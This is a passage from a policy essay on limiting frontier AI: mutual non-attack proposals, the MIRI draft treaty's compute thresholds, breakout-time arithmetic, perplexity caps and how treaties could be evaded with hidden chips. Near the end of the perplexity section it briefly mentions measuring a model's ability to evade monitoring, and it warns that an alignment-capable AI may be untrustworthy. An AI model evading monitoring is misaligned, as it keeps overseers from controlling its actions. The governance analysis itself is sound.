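Most strategists who wrote about these choices in 2026 preferred protection to sabotage. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while each keeps up with the other and protects itself better. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, without a single moment when an attack seems necessary, and he sees little sign that either government expects such a moment. His argument is weaker if an intelligence recursion is fast. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also favour resilience and better defences against AI-enabled weapons, and do not try to limit the pace of AI.

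CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) leaves open the option of attack and advises American officials to rehearse, in a simulation, when and how they might try to keep China from reaching AGI. An AI-generated summary in an incident database, OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), recast this as a proposal for military strikes. According to a South China Morning Post report quoted in *Quick Luddite Notes*, the think tank's Jacob Stokes did raise the possibility at an online event, saying that American agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such action. But CNAS also warns that it may be impossible to observe the moment when AGI arrives.

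Data centres have already become targets in an ordinary war. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The United States and China have meanwhile taken a first step towards the talks that MAIM's proponents and critics both recommend. In May 2026 their leaders discussed AI in Beijing and told officials to set up a channel for further discussion.

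## Breakout time in proposed agreements to limit AI

States could also agree to slow AI by accepting limits that inspectors check. As with nuclear breakout, such an agreement would be safe to join only if, when one party quit, the others could stop it before it built what the agreement banned.

Interest in limiting AI grew during 2026. In late July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "pace" AI, according to *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Lifland and colleagues use "pacing" to mean controlling how soon developers build AI with a given level of ability.

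### The MIRI draft

MIRI's researchers had already written a full draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence until someone can build it safely, which might take decades. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 computing operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. The limit is low, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had already used about four times as many operations. People could keep using existing models.

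Governments would find the world's existing AI chips and track new ones. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first work inside these facilities to check whether the chips were running old models or training new ones. Members would first punish a violation with diplomacy and sanctions, but could then disrupt the project by other means.

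The draft lets countries keep their chips, which it concedes might make breakout time too short. If countries instead scrapped the chips and the industry that makes them, a country that quit the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild. The draft accepts a shorter breakout time so that people can keep the benefits of existing AI, and it relies on inspection and a willingness to enforce the rules to compensate. It does not calculate how short the breakout time would be. Barnett and Scher had earlier listed the time a country would need to reach a given AI ability as an open research question.

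### How long would a dash take?

A simple estimate divides the work by the capacity, as it does for uranium. If a training run takes $C$ operations, and a country has $N$ chips that each do $r$ useful operations a second, the time is

$$T = \frac{C}{N r}$$

Suppose training a model with the forbidden ability takes 10^27 operations, and each chip performs 4 × 10^14 a second, roughly the speed of an H100 in a large training run. Training would take about 290 days with 100,000 chips and about eight years with 10,000. A large country could easily find 100,000 chips, which is less than 4 percent of ChinaTalk's estimate of the number Chinese companies could use.

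The work needed for one bomb stays the same from year to year in the uranium calculation, but the number of operations needed for a given AI ability falls as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that this number falls by a factor of three each year. The table applies that rate and keeps the number of chips fixed.

| Years of better methods | Operations needed | With 100,000 chips | With 10,000 chips |
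|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^27 | 290 days | 7.9 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^26 | 97 days | 2.6 years |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 32 days | 11 months |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^25 | 11 days | 3.5 months |

After one year, the breakout time has fallen from 290 days to about 97, although nobody has broken a rule or bought a chip. Governments that took four or five months to act, as Israel did over the Syrian reactor, could stop a breakout that began at the start of the year but would be too late to stop one that began at the end.

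The starting figure of 10^27 operations is a guess, and nobody knows the right figure to within a factor of ten. It is high by the standards of today's models. Synced's *Anthropic makes a rare disclosure of its loss curves* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations each, including the most capable at the time. If superintelligence takes 10^26 operations, the 100,000 chips would need 29 days, but if it takes 10^28, they would need eight years.

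### Chips, models and methods

Chips correspond to enrichment plants because inspectors can count both and a treaty can cap both. But chips have far more civilian uses than centrifuges, so governments are less willing to scrap them.

Trained models correspond to stocks of enriched uranium, because a country that already has a good model can skip much of the work. Developers first train a model to predict text (pretraining), then often improve it by rewarding it for success at practice tasks (reinforcement learning). *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that were about equally good at predicting text. Largely because of reinforcement learning, o3 scored 149 on a general measure of ability, while GPT-4o scored 127. An estimate of breakout time that assumes training from scratch is therefore too long for a country with a strong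 model, just as an estimate that assumed a start from natural uranium was too long for Iran.

In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think it plausible that further training alone could turn one of today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher. If so, those models are more like uranium enriched to 60 percent than to 5 percent. They would also be harder to remove than Iran's uranium was under the 2015 deal, because a government that deleted a model might still have a copy on a disk.

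Training methods have no good counterpart in calculations of nuclear breakout time. Better centrifuges also shorten breakout time, but a state has to build and install them first, and inspectors can see them arrive. A better training method can improve the output of every suitable chip a country owns as soon as its engineers learn it, without any new equipment for inspectors to count.

### Why the draft limits research too

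The parties could try to offset better methods by tightening the limits on chips. To keep the breakout time at 290 days, they would have to cut the number of chips by two-thirds every year. The largest group of chips that anyone could keep unmonitored would have to shrink at the same rate, from 16 H100s to less than one after three years. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, and they do not want governments to monitor those.

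A fixed ceiling would work no better. The draft's ceiling of 10^24 operations is a hundredth of 10^26, so if training efficiency triples each year, a legal training run could match the leading models of 2026 after about four years.

Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind most language models, cut the computing power needed by a factor of 7.2, according to the same 2024 estimate. Another jump of that size would shorten a breakout time of 290 days to about 40, possibly with little warning.

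The draft would therefore ban research aimed at more capable general AI, along with research that would make the treaty harder to verify. It would still allow work on specific applications such as self-driving cars. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) guesses that making the banned research a crime would cut the effort put into it to between 1 and 10 percent of its former level. If progress slowed in proportion, the threefold improvement that now takes a year would take between 10 and 100 years. That slowdown would preserve far more breakout time than any plausible cut in chips.

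It is doubtful whether governments could verify such a ban. Scher cites a finding that developers had worked out about half of the innovations in two models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, on the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. He knows of no way to find every group of chips that small. Verification is made easier by the fact that many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need more chips to test them. Governments could also watch researchers individually, since probably only tens of thousands of people at most can do this work. But watching researchers will help less as AI systems take over the research, because copying a program is far easier than training a scientist.

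Scher lists 28 measures that might help, including rewards for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers and AI tools that check companies' code for forbidden work. Some have precedents. The US nuclear regulator has kept inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. The treaty banning chemical weapons lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, though none has ever done so. Scher does not claim that all 28 are ready or even desirable, and several would be very intrusive. Together they would probably mostly slow forbidden research rather than stop it.

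The ban would also need a workable definition of what it prohibits. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, try to write one for a limit on computing power. They conclude that the boundaries are too fuzzy for a perfect test, and would rather restrict some harmless work than let companies relabel dangerous work as harmless. That is reasonable for a rule about how companies divide up their chips, but harder to accept for a ban under which a misjudgement could send a scientist to prison.

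### Limits set by the companies

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

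Altman and Brockman want to measure ability mainly by perplexity, as OpenAI's chief scientist had suggested eight days earlier (Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that always gives the correct next piece of text a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10. An advantage of perplexity is that it is a single number companies already track.

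Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own figures. Ifeng Tech's *OpenAI proposes an AI "speed limit" and Anthropic responds* (2026) sets out three drawbacks Kaplan saw. First, perplexity misses what a model gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower on general ability, so a cap would have stopped the weaker model first. Second, companies could worsen a model's perplexity without making the model weaker. Third, a cap on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce AI that departs from what people intend. Kaplan would also track a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up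 AI research.

Larsen and colleagues give an extreme example of how a company could cheat. A model that never wrote the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it would assign zero probability to any text containing that letter. Auditors would catch this trick but might miss subtler ones.

A more serious problem for breakout time is that a perplexity cap leaves companies free to keep improving their methods. They would build up unused discoveries, and a company that broke the cap could catch up very quickly. Breakout time would therefore get shorter the longer everyone obeyed. Larsen and colleagues see a remarkable acceleration in Pachocki's figures over the past year or so, which makes this more worrying. The figures do not separate better methods from larger training runs, however, so they cannot replace the threefold estimate. Larsen and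 colleagues still support a cap, since it would slow development for a while and might never end in a rush. They would support it much more strongly if it also restricted research on pretraining.

Any agreement to limit AI would need auditors who know what companies do with their chips. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every such limit can fail if someone does the forbidden work on unmonitored chips.

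### Secret projects, rivals and lost benefits

The same weakness threatens a treaty between states. At the draft's price, 10,000 H100s would cost a little over $300 million, which many governments could afford. Those chips could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 290 days. ChinaTalk estimates that smugglers brought 45 times that many H100-equivalents into China despite American export controls. Under a treaty, more governments would be looking for chips, but they would also have to find the millions that companies had already bought. Scher and colleagues admit that leaders might have to choose between letting a secret project finish first and abandoning the treaty to build superintelligence themselves.

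It is also unclear why the major powers would sign. Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that neither the United States nor China was worried enough to stop. Boudreaux and colleagues argue, in Hatz's summary, that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. On this view, a comparable AI agreement is unlikely until the major powers agree on what would make AI stable or dangerous.

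Others think a halt would be wrong even if it were possible. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" (quoted in Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). He does not want authoritarian states to build AI first, expects great benefits from it and believes companies can build it safely. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, is open to adjusting the speed of development, but thinks stopping and then resuming in a worse position would be a blunder.

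The fear of falling behind is strongest if the United States slows down alone. Scher and colleagues think this would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the country has room to slow down because it has about nine times China's AI computing power. That is a good argument for a modest slowdown while the chip controls hold, but not for stopping alone for decades.

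The objection about lost benefits is harder to answer. The draft would keep today's models in use, but the world would lose whatever better general models could have achieved. Scher and colleagues accept this loss because they believe superintelligence built with present methods would probably cause human extinction, and they argue that even a 10 percent chance would justify a halt. Someone who thinks the risk is far lower has much less reason to accept decades of restrictions.

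### What would the time be for?

Most of these researchers want time to work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend, but they disagree about how much they need. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that from January 2027 companies spend no more than 15 percent of their computing power on making AI more capable. They estimate that this would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They do not expect a year to be enough to solve alignment, and would use it mainly to put a more durable policy in place. Barnett and Scher think alignment research might take decades. Scher and colleagues say that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also not be enough.

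Some AI companies hope to speed up alignment research by having AI do it. Scher and colleagues call this an irresponsible gamble, because an AI able to solve alignment might be too dangerous to trust. Hatz describes a related warning from the philosopher Toby Ord, who studied how Soviet spies kept up with the American bomb project. Ord concluded that developers should not leave safety work until just before they build powerful AI, because their secrets would leak and rivals would be close behind.

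The MIRI draft has no fixed expiry dates, unlike the Iran deal. It suggests lifting the restrictions once alignment researchers have a record of solving problems over several years and broadly agree on which methods work. These are sensible tests of success, but a government cannot use them to predict how much progress each year of delay would bring, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

A halt would also make part of the research harder. Scientists could keep studying existing models, but Scher and colleagues expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in more capable models, which the treaty would ban. They suggest that, before the restrictions end, governments might create a single, cautious AI project under worldwide monitoring.
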